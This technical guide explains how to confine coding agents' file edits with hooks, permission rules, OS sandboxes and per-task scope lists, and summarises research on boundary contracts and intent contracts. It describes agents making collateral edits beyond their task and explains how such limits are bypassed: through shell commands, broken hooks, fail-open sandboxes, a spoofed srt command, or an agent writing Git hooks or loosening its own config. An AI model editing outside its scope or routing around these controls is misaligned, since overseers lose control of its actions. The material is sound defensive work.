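Anthropic publishes an example that blocks edits to any path containing `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. Because it looks for those strings anywhere in the path, it also blocks a harmless template called `.env.example`. A pattern could do most of that job. The following script does something that a pattern cannot, and lets the agent edit the shop's `format.py` only on a branch whose name starts with `format-`:

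```bash
#!/bin/bash
FILE=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')
BRANCH=$(git branch --show-current)
case "$BRANCH:$FILE" in
  format-*:*) exit 0 ;;
  *src/dates/format.py)
    echo "Blocked: edit format.py only on a format- branch" >&2
    exit 2 ;;
esac
exit 0
```

The developer saves it as `.claude/hooks/branch-check.sh`, makes it executable with `chmod +x`, and registers it in the project's settings file:

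```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "\"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\"/.claude/hooks/branch-check.sh"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A broken hook usually lets the edit through. If the hook exits with a code other than 0 or 2 and outputs no valid JSON, Claude Code normally reports an error and carries on with the call. A developer can change this by setting the hook's `onFailure` field to `block`. That setting wouldn't help if `jq`, which this script uses to read its JSON input, were missing, because the script would find no file name, match nothing and return 0. Asking the agent for an edit that the hook should block is a good way to test a new hook.

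Hooks can add restrictions to path rules but cannot lift them. Claude Code refuses a call that matches a deny rule even if a hook approves it, and a hook can block a call that matches an allow rule. When several hooks run on the same call, the most restrictive decision applies. A developer could therefore create an allowlist that also works in auto mode by writing a hook that refuses every path outside a list.

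A hook receives the tool's arguments, so it could also restrict edits to particular parts of a permitted file. For example, a script might refuse an edit to `parse.py` when the text to be replaced is in `strip_ordinal()`. Searching that text for the function's name would be unreliable, because an edit may replace a line in the middle of the function without including its name. The script would have to find the text in the file and work out which function contains it, and would need separate logic for a tool that replaces the whole file. For conditions that call for judgement, Anthropic also offers hooks that ask a Claude model to decide, but these reintroduce the uncertainty that a fixed rule avoids.

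### Similar rules in other harnesses

The agent harness WorkBuddy uses almost the same notation. Its *Permission Rules* lists the same four kinds of path, but a pattern with a single slash always starts at the project root, so in WorkBuddy the shop developer's rule for `format.py` would presumably have worked from her personal settings. WorkBuddy also ignores case when matching paths. Because rules that look identical can protect different files in the two programs, a team that uses both should test each set separately.

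Slides from UT Austin compare Codex's approval policy to Claude Code's permission rules, since both control when the agent has to ask for approval. But Codex limits what the agent can change mainly through its sandbox.

### What tool rules miss in the shell

Anthropic warns that path rules don't reliably restrict programs that the agent starts from the shell, and WorkBuddy's deny rules carry a similar warning. Claude Code partly addresses this problem when it can determine from a command which file will change. For example, it applies `Edit` deny rules to files that receive a command's redirected output.

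To keep a code formatter from rewriting `format.py`, the developer could add a rule that denies the formatter by name. But the rule matches the text of the command, and Anthropic says it catches the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. It would probably stop most accidental reformatting, but it wouldn't stop a test script from calling the formatter.

Hooks that run only on the editing tools also miss changes made through shell commands. Anthropic suggests adding a hook that scans the repository at the end of each turn, or one that also runs on shell commands and lists the changed files with `git status`. An end-of-turn scan finds a change after it has happened, which is often enough for collateral edits that a developer can revert. Preventing the change requires a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox uses the paths in existing permission rules, so a well-anchored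 deny rule for `format.py` can apply to both the editing tools and the sandbox.

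## Making directories read-only through the operating system

A sandbox can make a directory read-only because every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file for writing, and the kernel can deny the request. This applies to the formatter that rewrites `format.py` whether the agent ran it directly or a test script started it.

The limit also applies to any process that a restricted process starts. According to OpenAI, a limit on the test runner in Codex covers any script the tests call and any program that script calls.

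Besides the MCP servers already mentioned, each harness leaves other components outside its sandbox. For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* lists app connectors, browser tools and any command that somebody has approved to run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, hooks and the status line command also run with the user's full access. To sandbox these and the editing tools together, the developer has to start Claude Code itself inside a sandbox.

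### How the operating system refuses a write

**Read-only mounts and containers.** A mount makes a set of files appear at some point in the directory tree, and the kernel can refuse every write that goes through it. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, built from such mounts. With Docker, a widely used container program, the shop's developer could run the whole harness like this, where `agent-image` stands for an image with the harness installed:

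```bash
docker run --rm -it \
  -v "$PWD":/shop:ro \
  -v "$PWD/src/dates":/shop/src/dates \
  -v "$PWD/tests/dates":/shop/tests/dates \
  -w /shop agent-image
```

The first `-v` line mounts the repository read-only, and the next two mount two of its directories again as writable. The restriction also applies to the editing tools, because they run in the same container.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the harness (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs outside a Linux sandbox and sends every command into it. The commands can access only the folders the developer allows. Hiding a folder is stricter than making it read-only, and it would not suit the shop because its tests have to read `src/orders/`.

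**Bubblewrap** (`bwrap`) is a Linux program that runs a command with a private set of mounts, normally without administrator rights. According to third-party documentation on Mintlify, Codex uses it to mount the whole file system read-only, then makes selected directories writable, and finally makes `.git` and `.codex` read-only again. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up rights. The process lists the directories it can still write to, and the kernel then blocks writes anywhere else by that process or any process it starts. Landlock rules only grant access, and each grant covers everything below the directory, so it is hard to keep `.git` read-only inside a writable workspace. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock for file limits on Linux, but version 0.115 moved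 to bubblewrap, and Landlock is now a fallback. The difficulty of protecting `.git` may be one reason for the change.

**Seatbelt**, Apple's sandbox, is part of macOS, so neither harness needs extra software there. Codex generates a text profile listing the permitted operations and paths, then runs each command under it with Apple's `sandbox-exec` program.

An agent that runs under its own user account can write only where someone has given that account access. If it runs under the developer's account instead, removing the write permission from `format.py` with `chmod` does little, because that account can restore the permission. Codex uses separate accounts on Windows. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, OpenAI first attached an artificial identity called `sandbox-write` to commands and granted it write access to chosen directories. A later version, the "elevated" sandbox,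 creates dedicated Windows accounts during setup and runs commands under them. OpenAI describes this version as stronger.

When any of these mechanisms refuses a write, the program receives an error code, and its error message goes back to the model as ordinary command output. A read-only mount usually produces "Read-only file system", Landlock or a separate Linux account "Permission denied", and Seatbelt "Operation not permitted". A Python script on Linux might end with this line:

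```text
OSError: [Errno 30] Read-only file system: 'README.md'
```

An agent can't tell from that message that someone set the limit on purpose, and could mistake it for a system fault. A hook can return a reason when it blocks an edit. With a sandbox, the developer can explain the limit in the project's instruction file instead.

### The three Codex modes

Codex has offered the same three sandbox modes for some time, and OpenAI describes them as follows:

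- In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In `workspace-write` mode, it can edit files and run routine commands within the workspace.
- In `danger-full-access` mode, it runs without a sandbox.

When it starts, Codex recommends `workspace-write` for a folder under version control and `read-only` for any other folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. The `/status` command lists all the directories in the workspace.

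A separate setting, the approval policy, determines whether Codex can ask to act outside the sandbox. Under `on-request` it can ask, while under `never` it has to work within the sandbox's limits. The difference matters for collateral changes, especially in Auto-review mode, where a second agent answers the requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. The reviewer's policy covers data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. A new paragraph in `README.md` is none of these, so the reviewer would probably approve it. A developer who needs the boundary to hold should therefore choose `never`.

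A writable root is a directory under which the sandbox permits writing. In `workspace-write` mode, the workspace is a writable root, and the setting `sandbox_workspace_write.writable_roots` adds more. OpenAI has published internal settings that add `~/development`, a directory that may hold many projects. Because the setting can only widen the writable area, someone who wants less than the whole workspace to be writable could start Codex in a subdirectory or use a permission profile.

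### Why `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only

Codex keeps three directories in a writable root read-only, along with everything below them: `.git`, which holds the repository's history and settings; `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings for the project; and `.agents`. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex keeps that directory read-only too.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) says these directories are read-only to prevent direct changes to `.codex/config.toml` and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit. An agent that could write a hook could have its code run outside the sandbox at the developer's next commit, and an agent that could edit the config file might loosen its own limits for later sessions.

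This protection also blocks `git commit`, which has to write the new commit and update the branch inside `.git`. Commands that only read, such as `git diff`, still work. Undoing a stray edit with `git restore` fails too, because the command first creates a lock file in `.git`. Codex then has to ask for permission to run the command outside the sandbox, or leave the commit to the developer. The shop loses little if the developer commits by hand, since that is a natural time to read the diff.

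A linked Git worktree is a second working copy that shares its history with the main repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, when a Claude Code session runs in a linked worktree, sandboxed commands may write to the shared `.git` directory so that `git commit` works, but not to its `hooks` directory or `config` file.

### Why the whole workspace is writable by default

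OpenAI says it aims for conservative defaults that still allow useful work. Write access across the workspace lets Codex edit source code without asking about each change. Commands can read most of the disk because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the repository. Network access is off so that a command can't upload what it reads. OpenAI acknowledges that harm is still possible within these limits, such as malicious code added to an installed package under `node_modules`, which might not appear in `git status`.

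According to OpenAI, Codex restricts commands on the developer's own machine instead of moving them into a container because many developers have adapted their laptops to their work over time, and reproducing that environment in Docker takes effort. Some workflows also need tools that run only on the host.

These are good reasons for a default meant to prevent serious harm with few interruptions. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and some of those would have fallen outside a narrower writable area. But the default doesn't prevent collateral changes within a project, and Codex would permit all six edits in the shop's table.

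### Limiting the shop's agent to two directories

Codex's permission profiles, which OpenAI still labels as beta, can set different access for different parts of a workspace. A profile is a named set of rules that mark paths as `read`, `write` or `deny`, where `deny` blocks both reading and writing. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path. In Claude Code, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so an allowlist is much easier to write in Codex.

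Codex has three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, and a new profile can extend either of the first two. The shop's developer starts from `:read-only` and adds what the task needs, in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
default_permissions = "dates-only"
approval_policy = "never"

[permissions.dates-only]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.dates-only.filesystem]
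":tmpdir" = "write"
":slash_tmp" = "write"

[permissions.dates-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"src/dates" = "write"
"tests/dates" = "write"
```

`:tmpdir` stands for the directory named in `$TMPDIR`, and `:slash_tmp` stands for `/tmp`. Paths under `:workspace_roots` are relative to the workspace, so she has to start Codex at the top of the repository.

Older settings can override the profile. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, or if she starts Codex with `--sandbox`, Codex normally uses the older setting and ignores `default_permissions`. A forgotten `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"` would make the whole repository writable again.

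The profile blocks the new paragraph in `README.md`, but it also blocks the edit to `export.py` that the task needs, and it permits the tidying of `format.py`. Two more lines at the end of the file should correct both:

```toml
"src/dates/format.py" = "read"
"src/orders/export.py" = "write"
```

| Edit | `:workspace` | `dates-only` | With the two extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_date()` in `parse.py` | permitted | permitted | permitted |
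| New test in `test_parse.py` | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Cutoff time in `export.py` | permitted | refused | permitted |
| Tidying `format.py` | permitted | permitted | refused |
| Paragraph in `README.md` | permitted | refused | refused |
| `strip_ordinal()` in `parse.py` | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The developer could write the `export.py` line only after learning that the task needed it. In the first run, the agent would presumably have fixed `parse_date()`, seen the export test fail, and been unable to finish.

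Rules for single files are also more likely to fail than rules for directories. Many programs save a file by writing a new copy next to it and renaming the copy over the original. This fails for `export.py` if the rest of `src/orders/` is read-only, even though the file itself is writable. According to OpenAI, Codex also rejects write rules that the operating system cannot enforce. If the single-file rule fails, the alternative is to make `src/orders/` writable and check the diff for changes to the other files there.

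### What the tests need to write

The agent has to run the test suite, and test programs write their own files. If a profile covers only the source directories, some of those writes fail. The table lists common cases for a Python project like the shop's.

| What a test run writes | Usual location | If the location is read-only | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | `$TMPDIR` or `/tmp` | Tests that use them fail | Make both writable |
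| Compiled Python files | `__pycache__` beside each source file | Python carries on without saving them | None needed |
| pytest's record of the last run | `.pytest_cache` at the top of the repository | pytest prints a warning | Run `pytest -o cache_dir=/tmp/pytest-cache` |
| Data on which lines the tests ran | `.coverage` at the top of the repository | The coverage tool reports an error | Set `COVERAGE_FILE` to a path in `/tmp` |
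| Build output | Often `build/` | The build fails | Make `build` writable |

Moving a cache to `/tmp` is better than making the top of the repository writable, because a writable top level would let the agent edit `README.md` again. The agent can also put throwaway scripts in `/tmp`, which keeps them out of the repository.

A build directory needs its own line in the profile, `"build" = "write"`, and may have to exist before the session starts. Anthropic says its own sandbox runtime applies write permissions on Linux only to paths that already exist. Package managers often keep caches in the home directory, so a task that installs dependencies may need network access and write access to one of those caches.

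### The same limit in Claude Code

The sandbox in Claude Code is off by default, and a developer turns it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. Shell commands can then write to the working directory, a temporary directory for that user, and any directory the developer has added to the session. Claude Code does not sandbox commands on native Windows, so a Windows user who wants the sandbox has to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

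The settings `allowWrite` and `denyWrite`, under `sandbox.filesystem`, widen and narrow the writable area. Unlike in path rules, a single leading slash in these settings means the root of the disk. According to Anthropic, `denyWrite` takes precedence over `allowWrite` in the runtime on which the sandbox is built. The developer therefore can't close the repository and reopen two directories, as she did in Codex. She has to name what should stay closed:

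```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/README.md)",
      "Edit(/src/orders/**)",
      "Edit(/src/payments/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Each `Edit` rule here also applies in the sandbox. The list is still a denylist, though, so a new directory will be writable until somebody adds it to the list.

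Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the `srt` command, is closer to the Codex profile. It can wrap the whole Claude Code process, including its editing tools, and the developer can list `src/dates`, `tests/dates`, a temporary directory and Claude Code's own configuration paths as the only writable paths.

The last line of the settings file sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. By default, Claude may retry them if the user, the classifier or an existing allow rule approves, depending on the session. A rule such as `Bash(pytest *)`, which a developer might add so that the agent can run tests, would also allow `pytest` to run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox.

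Turning on the sandbox can also remove a permission check. In its auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even when the session is in Manual mode, where edits made with an editing tool require approval. The agent can then run a formatter on `format.py` without approval if no rule protects the file.

### Checking the limit with two writes

A misspelled path or an ignored profile leaves no trace until an unwanted edit gets through, so the developer should test the limit before she relies on it. Codex can run a single command under a profile without involving the model. On Linux:

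```bash
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile dates-only touch src/orders/probe
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile dates-only touch src/dates/probe
rm src/dates/probe
```

`touch` creates an empty file. The first command should fail with "Read-only file system" or a similar message, and the second should succeed. On macOS, `macos` replaces `linux`, and the `--log-denials` option records what the sandbox blocked.

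She needs to try both the forbidden write and the permitted one. If she tried only the forbidden write, a sandbox that blocked every write would pass the test, and the agent would be unable to fix anything. The permitted write would succeed even without a sandbox, so it can't show on its own that the restriction works.

These commands test the profile, but not whether a session uses it. To test that, she can start Codex as usual and ask the agent to create the same two files, first with a shell command and then with its editing tool. She can also ask it to run a short Python script that writes to `src/orders/` to check whether the limit also applies to child processes.

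In Claude Code, the developer also has to make the request through the agent. A command she types herself at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it would succeed, and she might wrongly conclude that the limit had failed. If Claude offers to retry the forbidden write without the sandbox, she should decline.

### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox may be missing on a machine where everyone assumes it is running. Bubblewrap might not be installed. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block it by default from creating the private environment it needs, and some container hosts do the same. The harness then either runs the command without protection (failing open) or refuses to run it (failing closed).

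GitLab, a platform for hosting and testing code, runs its agents in a sandbox that can fail open. The agents carry out tasks called flows on a runner, the machine that handles a project's automated jobs, and GitLab wraps each flow in Anthropic's sandbox runtime (SRT). GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the wrapper works only if the job's container image includes the runtime and the job has enough privileges. If either condition fails, the flow still runs, but without the limits on files and network access, and the job log contains a warning that begins "SRT found but can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges)". In a post on testing these limits, GitLab warns that a flow can run normally without being protected.

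Few people read the logs of successful jobs, so a team could accidentally disable the sandbox by changing its container image and only find out months later, when the agent makes an edit the sandbox should have blocked.

Since version 19.6, GitLab has had a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With this setting on, a job fails if the sandbox command, `srt`, is missing, and the log gives the reason. A project can't turn the requirement off in its own configuration file. But GitLab only checks that a command named `srt` exists, and a project with a custom image or setup script can give that name to any program, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for those projects.

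Claude Code also fails open unless the developer sets `failIfUnavailable`, as in the settings above, which makes it exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable. Codex generally fails closed. On macOS it refuses to run a command whose limits the system can't enforce, and on Linux it refuses combinations of readable and writable paths that its fallback can't handle.

Failing open may be tolerable for a developer at her own terminal, because she can see the warning and will probably read the diff, but an unattended job should fail closed. The job can also test the sandbox by attempting one forbidden write inside it and stopping if the write succeeds. GitLab's sandbox leaves the working directory and `/tmp` writable, so in a GitLab flow the test has to write somewhere else. This also means that an agent could edit `README.md` even when the sandbox starts correctly.

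## Giving one task its own list of editable files

A task scope is the set of files an agent may edit for one task. The path rules and sandbox profiles described so far stay the same from one task to the next, so they work well for files that no task should change. But some files are off limits only for certain tasks. The agent must not edit `format.py` while fixing `parse_date()`, for example, but a later task may be to rewrite it. To write a task scope, someone has to predict which files the task will need.

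### What a list stops and what it blocks

Let N be the files the task needs, T the files an unrestricted agent would touch, and A the files the list allows. The collateral files are T − N, the files in T that are not in N. The limit then has three effects:

- It stops the files in T − N that are outside A.
- It lets through the files in T − N that are inside A.
- It blocks needed work on the files in N that are outside A.

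For the shop's bug fix, N consists of `parse.py`, `test_parse.py` and `export.py`. T adds `format.py` and `README.md`, so there are two collateral files.

| Allowed files (A) | Collateral files stopped | Needed files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| `src/dates/` and `tests/dates/` | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| `parse.py` and `test_parse.py` | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| `parse.py`, `test_parse.py` and `export.py` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

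Narrowing the list from two directories to two files stops the agent from tidying `format.py`. A shorter list does more harm only if it drops a file that the task needs, and this one doesn't, because `export.py` was missing from both lists. None of the lists affects the rewrite of `strip_ordinal()`, since `parse.py` has to be in A.

The developer can't do this calculation in advance. The developer learns N only once the fix works, and nobody observes T if the limit is effective. The calculation also depends on a restricted agent attempting the same edits as an unrestricted one.

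A team can estimate how often its lists would block needed work. It can take, say, the last fifty merged fixes, write a list for each using only what was known before the fix, and count the changed files that are not on the list. The count will be somewhat too high because developers also change files that the fix didn't require.

### Where the list comes from

The issue, "make `parse_date()` accept time zones", names one function. A search for its definition finds `parse.py`, and the team tests every fix, so `test_parse.py` is also editable. These two files make up the third list in the table, which blocks edits to `export.py`.

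**The dependency graph**, the record of which files use which others, can fill that gap. A text search is a rough substitute:

```bash
git grep -lw parse_date
```

This command lists `export.py` if the file calls the function by name, but would miss it if the dates arrived through another module. In work by Do and colleagues, a tool that reported only a file's direct imports caused a similar problem. Agents could assume its output was complete and stop looking, which partly explains why they still failed to read files they needed.

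The search can also return too many files. If a function has callers in forty files, it lists all forty, though perhaps only one compares the result with a time that has no zone. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, make the general point that a file can be relevant to a task without being a proper place to edit. Someone still has to choose among the files that the dependency graph provides.

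**Past commits** show which files usually change together:

```bash
git log --full-diff --format= --name-only -- src/dates/parse.py |
  sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

Suppose 20 commits have changed `parse.py`, and 17 of them also changed `test_parse.py`, six changed `format.py` and one changed `export.py`. A rule that allows any file with at least five shared commits would include `format.py` and exclude `export.py`, but this task needs `export.py` and not `format.py`. The commit history also includes past edits that were incidental to the work being done, so a file may rank high because people kept tidying it.

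**The agent's own proposal** is often the easiest source of the list. The agent reads the code without editing anything and lists the files it expects to change, perhaps as part of a plan that a person approves. It may well list `export.py`, but an agent inclined to tidy `format.py` may add that too, so somebody else has to check the proposal.

For a small fix, the best starting points for the list of editable files seem to be the issue, the usual test file and a search for callers of the code being changed. Commit history is more useful for raising questions about the list than for writing it.

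### Boundary Contracts

Eun and colleagues, who work at KPMG Korea, tested lists that a program draws up. Their Boundary Contract is a file that gives parts of a repository one of four roles for a task:

- *Editable* files are ones the agent may change.
- *Inspect-only* files may help the agent understand the task but should stay as they are.
- *Required* files, or kinds of file, should play a part in the finished work.
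- *Protected* files should not change.

For the shop, a contract using their field names might look like this:

```yaml
allowed_edit_paths:
  - src/dates/parse.py
  - tests/dates/test_parse.py
must_edit:
  - tests/dates/test_parse.py
inspect_only:
  - src/orders/export.py
must_not_edit:
  - README.md
```

The required role covers a case that an allowlist misses, in which an agent edits only allowed files but forgets the test. This contract is also wrong about `export.py`, which is an easy mistake to make about a file that only calls the function.

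To generate the contracts, the researchers first built a store of knowledge about the repository. It recorded which files people usually maintain together, what kinds of change recur (such as adding a field to a response), and which rules apply to each kind. For every request, a "proposal agent" looked up likely matches and wrote a file of candidate contracts. The coding agent then chose the best-fitting candidate and carried out the request.

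The pilot covered 40 tasks in one company repository with more than 2,900 Java and XML files. A Codex-based agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without. The researchers recorded beforehand which files each task should change, and they hid this record from the agent in both attempts.

| Result over 40 tasks | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
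| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Required behaviour covered | 43% | 67% |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

A strictly acceptable patch had all the required behaviour and tests, with no blocking defect and no sign that it might break something else.

Eun and colleagues measure the agent's choice of files with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of edited files that were expected) and recall (the share of expected files that the agent edited). The average F1 per task rose from 0.440 to 0.682. But a higher F1 does not guarantee a better patch. The shop's unrestricted agent edits five files, of which three are needed, so its precision is 0.6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. If it were restricted to `parse.py` and its test, its precision would be 1, its recall two thirds and its F1 0.8, but the order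 export would fail.

Together with the F1 score for all tasks pooled, the counts imply that the 40 tasks called for 108 edits. The agent made 46 of these without a contract and 74 with one, though the total number of edits it made was almost the same, 102 against 96.

A limit can reduce extra edits, but it can't make an agent edit a file that it has overlooked, so most of the gain in expected edits must come from the contract's other function, showing the agent where to look. Eun and colleagues looked separately at the 21 tasks in which both runs changed at least one of the same files. Extra edits in that group fell from 29 to 9, and strictly acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. In the other 19 tasks, acceptable patches rose from 2 to 7, so more than half of the overall gain came from tasks where the two runs worked in entirely different files. The fall in extra edits is better evidence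 for a boundary, although the researchers caution that their comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

The study was a pilot that ran each task once per condition, so chance may account for part of the difference. Nobody ran the repository's test suite on the patches. A language model drafted the assessments, and only one person checked them. Some runs failed because the contract was too narrow, but nobody measured how accurate the contracts were.

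Nothing enforced the contracts either; the agent received them as part of its instructions. Do and colleagues also tried instructions, but theirs were general rules, such as inspecting the relevant files first. With these rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands modified an unrelated file in 10.7% of runs, down from 15.2%, but failed the task in 47%, up from 40%. In smolagents, task failures rose from 32% to 44%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a list of specific files may well be more useful to an agent than advice to be careful.

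### Enforcing the list

In Claude Code, an allow rule for one task can't narrow a broader rule in the team's shared file, but a `PreToolUse` hook can refuse every path outside a list. The developer writes the scope in a file outside the workspace, `~/.task-scope`, with one path per line:

```text
src/dates/parse.py
tests/dates/test_parse.py
```

The hook, registered for `Edit|Write` like the earlier one, compares each call with that file:

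```bash
#!/bin/bash
FILE=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')
REL=${FILE#"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"/}
if [ -n "$REL" ] && grep -qxF -- "$REL" "$HOME/.task-scope"; then
  exit 0
fi
echo "Blocked: ${REL:-file} is outside the task scope. Say why the task needs it." >&2
exit 2
```

If `jq` or the scope file is missing, the script refuses every edit, so the developer will notice. It also blocks the editing tools from changing `~/.task-scope`, because that path isn't on the list. Each new file needs its own line in the scope file, which prevents leftover scripts but also means the developer has to list any new test file in advance.

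The hook doesn't cover the shell, so the developer also needs a sandbox with the same list, such as a Codex permission profile for each task. The `dates-only` profile shown earlier is an example, though the same uncertainty about rules for single files applies. Another option is a sandbox that takes its limits on the command line, so each run can have its own. The open-source program Nono, for example, lets the user name readable and writable paths when starting a command. In Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a security engineer at the software company Datadog praises its "fine-grained, per-command policies".

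### A trial that opened only the target file

Do and colleagues tested an enforced scope with Progent, a system that checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a policy. They wrote the policies by hand. For code generation, the policy let the agent modify only the file containing the target function and barred it from creating or deleting files.

Each figure below is the share of 600 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

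| Problem | smolagents | smolagents with Progent | OpenHands | OpenHands with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other code changed in the target file | 8.0% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Docstring changed | 13.8% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| Task not done | 10.3% | 10.8% | 45.2% | 26.7% |

The policy made little difference inside the target file, as expected from the set arithmetic. It also had few edits to block in other files, since even without it, smolagents never modified an unrelated file in these tasks and OpenHands did so in about 3% of runs.

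Do and colleagues don't report how many edits outside the target file got past Progent, since the policies forbid them. Assuming that Progent blocked all such edits seems reasonable for calls to an editing tool, but it is less safe for OpenHands, which can also edit the same files through its terminal.

The large fall in OpenHands's failures is hard to interpret, and the safer conclusion is that the policy didn't increase them. Without Progent, most failures came from one of the three kinds of code generation task, in which the agent had to return only the function and failed 95% of the time. The Progent figure is an average over all three kinds, so it doesn't show how much failures changed on that one. The judgments of whether the agent had done the task also came from a language model, which agreed with human annotators on only 72% of a sample.

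Even that result depends on the task design. Each task needed only one file, which the researchers knew in advance, so A always included it. The trial suggests that a correct scope does little harm, but it didn't test what happens when the scope leaves out a needed file like `export.py`.

### Widening the list during a task

With `~/.task-scope` as above, the hook blocks the shop's agent when it tries to edit `export.py` to fix the failing export test. If the developer responds by turning off the hook, the agent can finish the fix, but it can also tidy `format.py`.

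Eun and colleagues describe, but didn't test, three ways to handle a boundary that turns out to be too narrow. The harness can forbid any crossing, the agent can ask a person or another agent for an extension, or the agent can extend the boundary on its own and record why.

Letting the agent extend its own list provides little protection against the changes at issue here. An agent that thinks `format.py` needs tidying would add the file and honestly record that reason. The record helps a reviewer later, but it doesn't prevent the edit. Forbidding any crossing is the strictest choice, and it suits an unattended job if the job can stop and report which file it needed. For a developer at her desk, a request works best, provided that she adds one file and leaves the rest of the list in place:

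```bash
echo '# export test fails: cutoff has no time zone' >> ~/.task-scope
echo 'src/orders/export.py' >> ~/.task-scope
```

The hook reads the list file at every call, so the change takes effect immediately. It compares whole lines, so the comment doesn't affect matching, and a reviewer can see from the comment why the list grew. The scope now allows all three needed files and still blocks both collateral ones. Adding all of `src/orders/` would have given the same numbers for this task, but it would also have let the agent edit every other file in that directory.

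Before adding a file, the developer should ask what goes wrong without it. The agent can justify `export.py` with a failing test, but it could justify `format.py` only with a preference for consistent style. If she approves every request, the scope grows to T, the set of files the agent would have touched anyway. This is a real risk because users readily accept approval prompts.

In Codex, approving a command to run outside the sandbox is a clumsier way to widen a scope. The whole command then runs without the sandbox's limits, so it can edit other files too. If the agent will need a file more than once, adding a line to the profile and restarting Codex is safer.

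When someone is available to approve additions to the list, the developer can start with the shortest plausible one, because a missing file causes one interruption. An unattended job can't recover from a missing file as easily, so its list should include the likely callers, even if that lets some collateral changes through.

When the task is finished, the developer should delete the file. Otherwise the next task inherits permissions that nobody chose for it.

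### Declaring a scope at every step

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, go further and have the agent declare a new scope for every step. They divide the work between two models, the stronger of which plans but has no tools. For each step, the stronger model submits a contract containing a goal of at most 100 words, the user's request word for word, and the paths under which the step may write (its "write prefixes"). The contract also includes the internet hosts the step may contact and instructions for handling errors.

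Code checks that the quotation is genuine and that the scope stays within limits the developer configured. A contract can narrow those limits but not widen them. A smaller, trusted model then compares the goal with the user's words, decides how much of the goal the user authorised, and writes the tool call itself.

For the shop, the configured limit might be the whole repository. The first contract would declare `src/dates/parse.py`. After the planner had read the failing test, a later contract would declare `src/orders/export.py`. Nobody would have to know in advance that `export.py` needed editing, and at each step the editing tools could change only the declared file.

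To imitate an agent that widens its task, Wang and colleagues secretly added a harmless request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The trusted model and the checking code kept the original. In one set of 24 runs on eight small projects, the user asked for four changes and the planner saw five. The system made all four requested changes in every run and never made the fifth. For comparison, the researchers had the trusted model approve or refuse commands that the planner wrote. This also avoided the extra change, but completed the four requested ones in only 19 runs. As a reviewer, the trusted model had to refuse a whole command even if most of it was legitimate, whereas in the original system it could carry out the authorised part.

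The added request was never in the user's message, so a contract that quoted it failed the quotation check. Collateral changes in ordinary work are harder to catch, because the agent can quote a real request and interpret it too broadly. The shop's agent could quote "make `parse_date()` accept time zones" and propose adding a paragraph about the change to `README.md`. The trusted model would then have to judge whether the quoted request covered that paragraph.

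Wang and colleagues' other experiment shows how such judgements can fail. It used 96 ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up stored files, rather than edit code. With contracts, 10 runs changed something the user had not authorised, compared with 15 when the planning model worked alone, but this difference could be chance. After the researchers clarified one confusing term in the prompts, the figures were 29 with contracts and 14 without. The system with contracts acted in many more of those runs, and about the same share of its actions went wrong. In every failure, the planner had picked the wrong objects, and the trusted model couldn't check the choice because it had no access to the environment or tool output.

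In the original 96 runs, the planner named each of the 56 changed objects in the goal of the contract that led to its change, so a reviewer could find each mistake by comparing the contracts with the request. The median run took 179 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the planning model alone.

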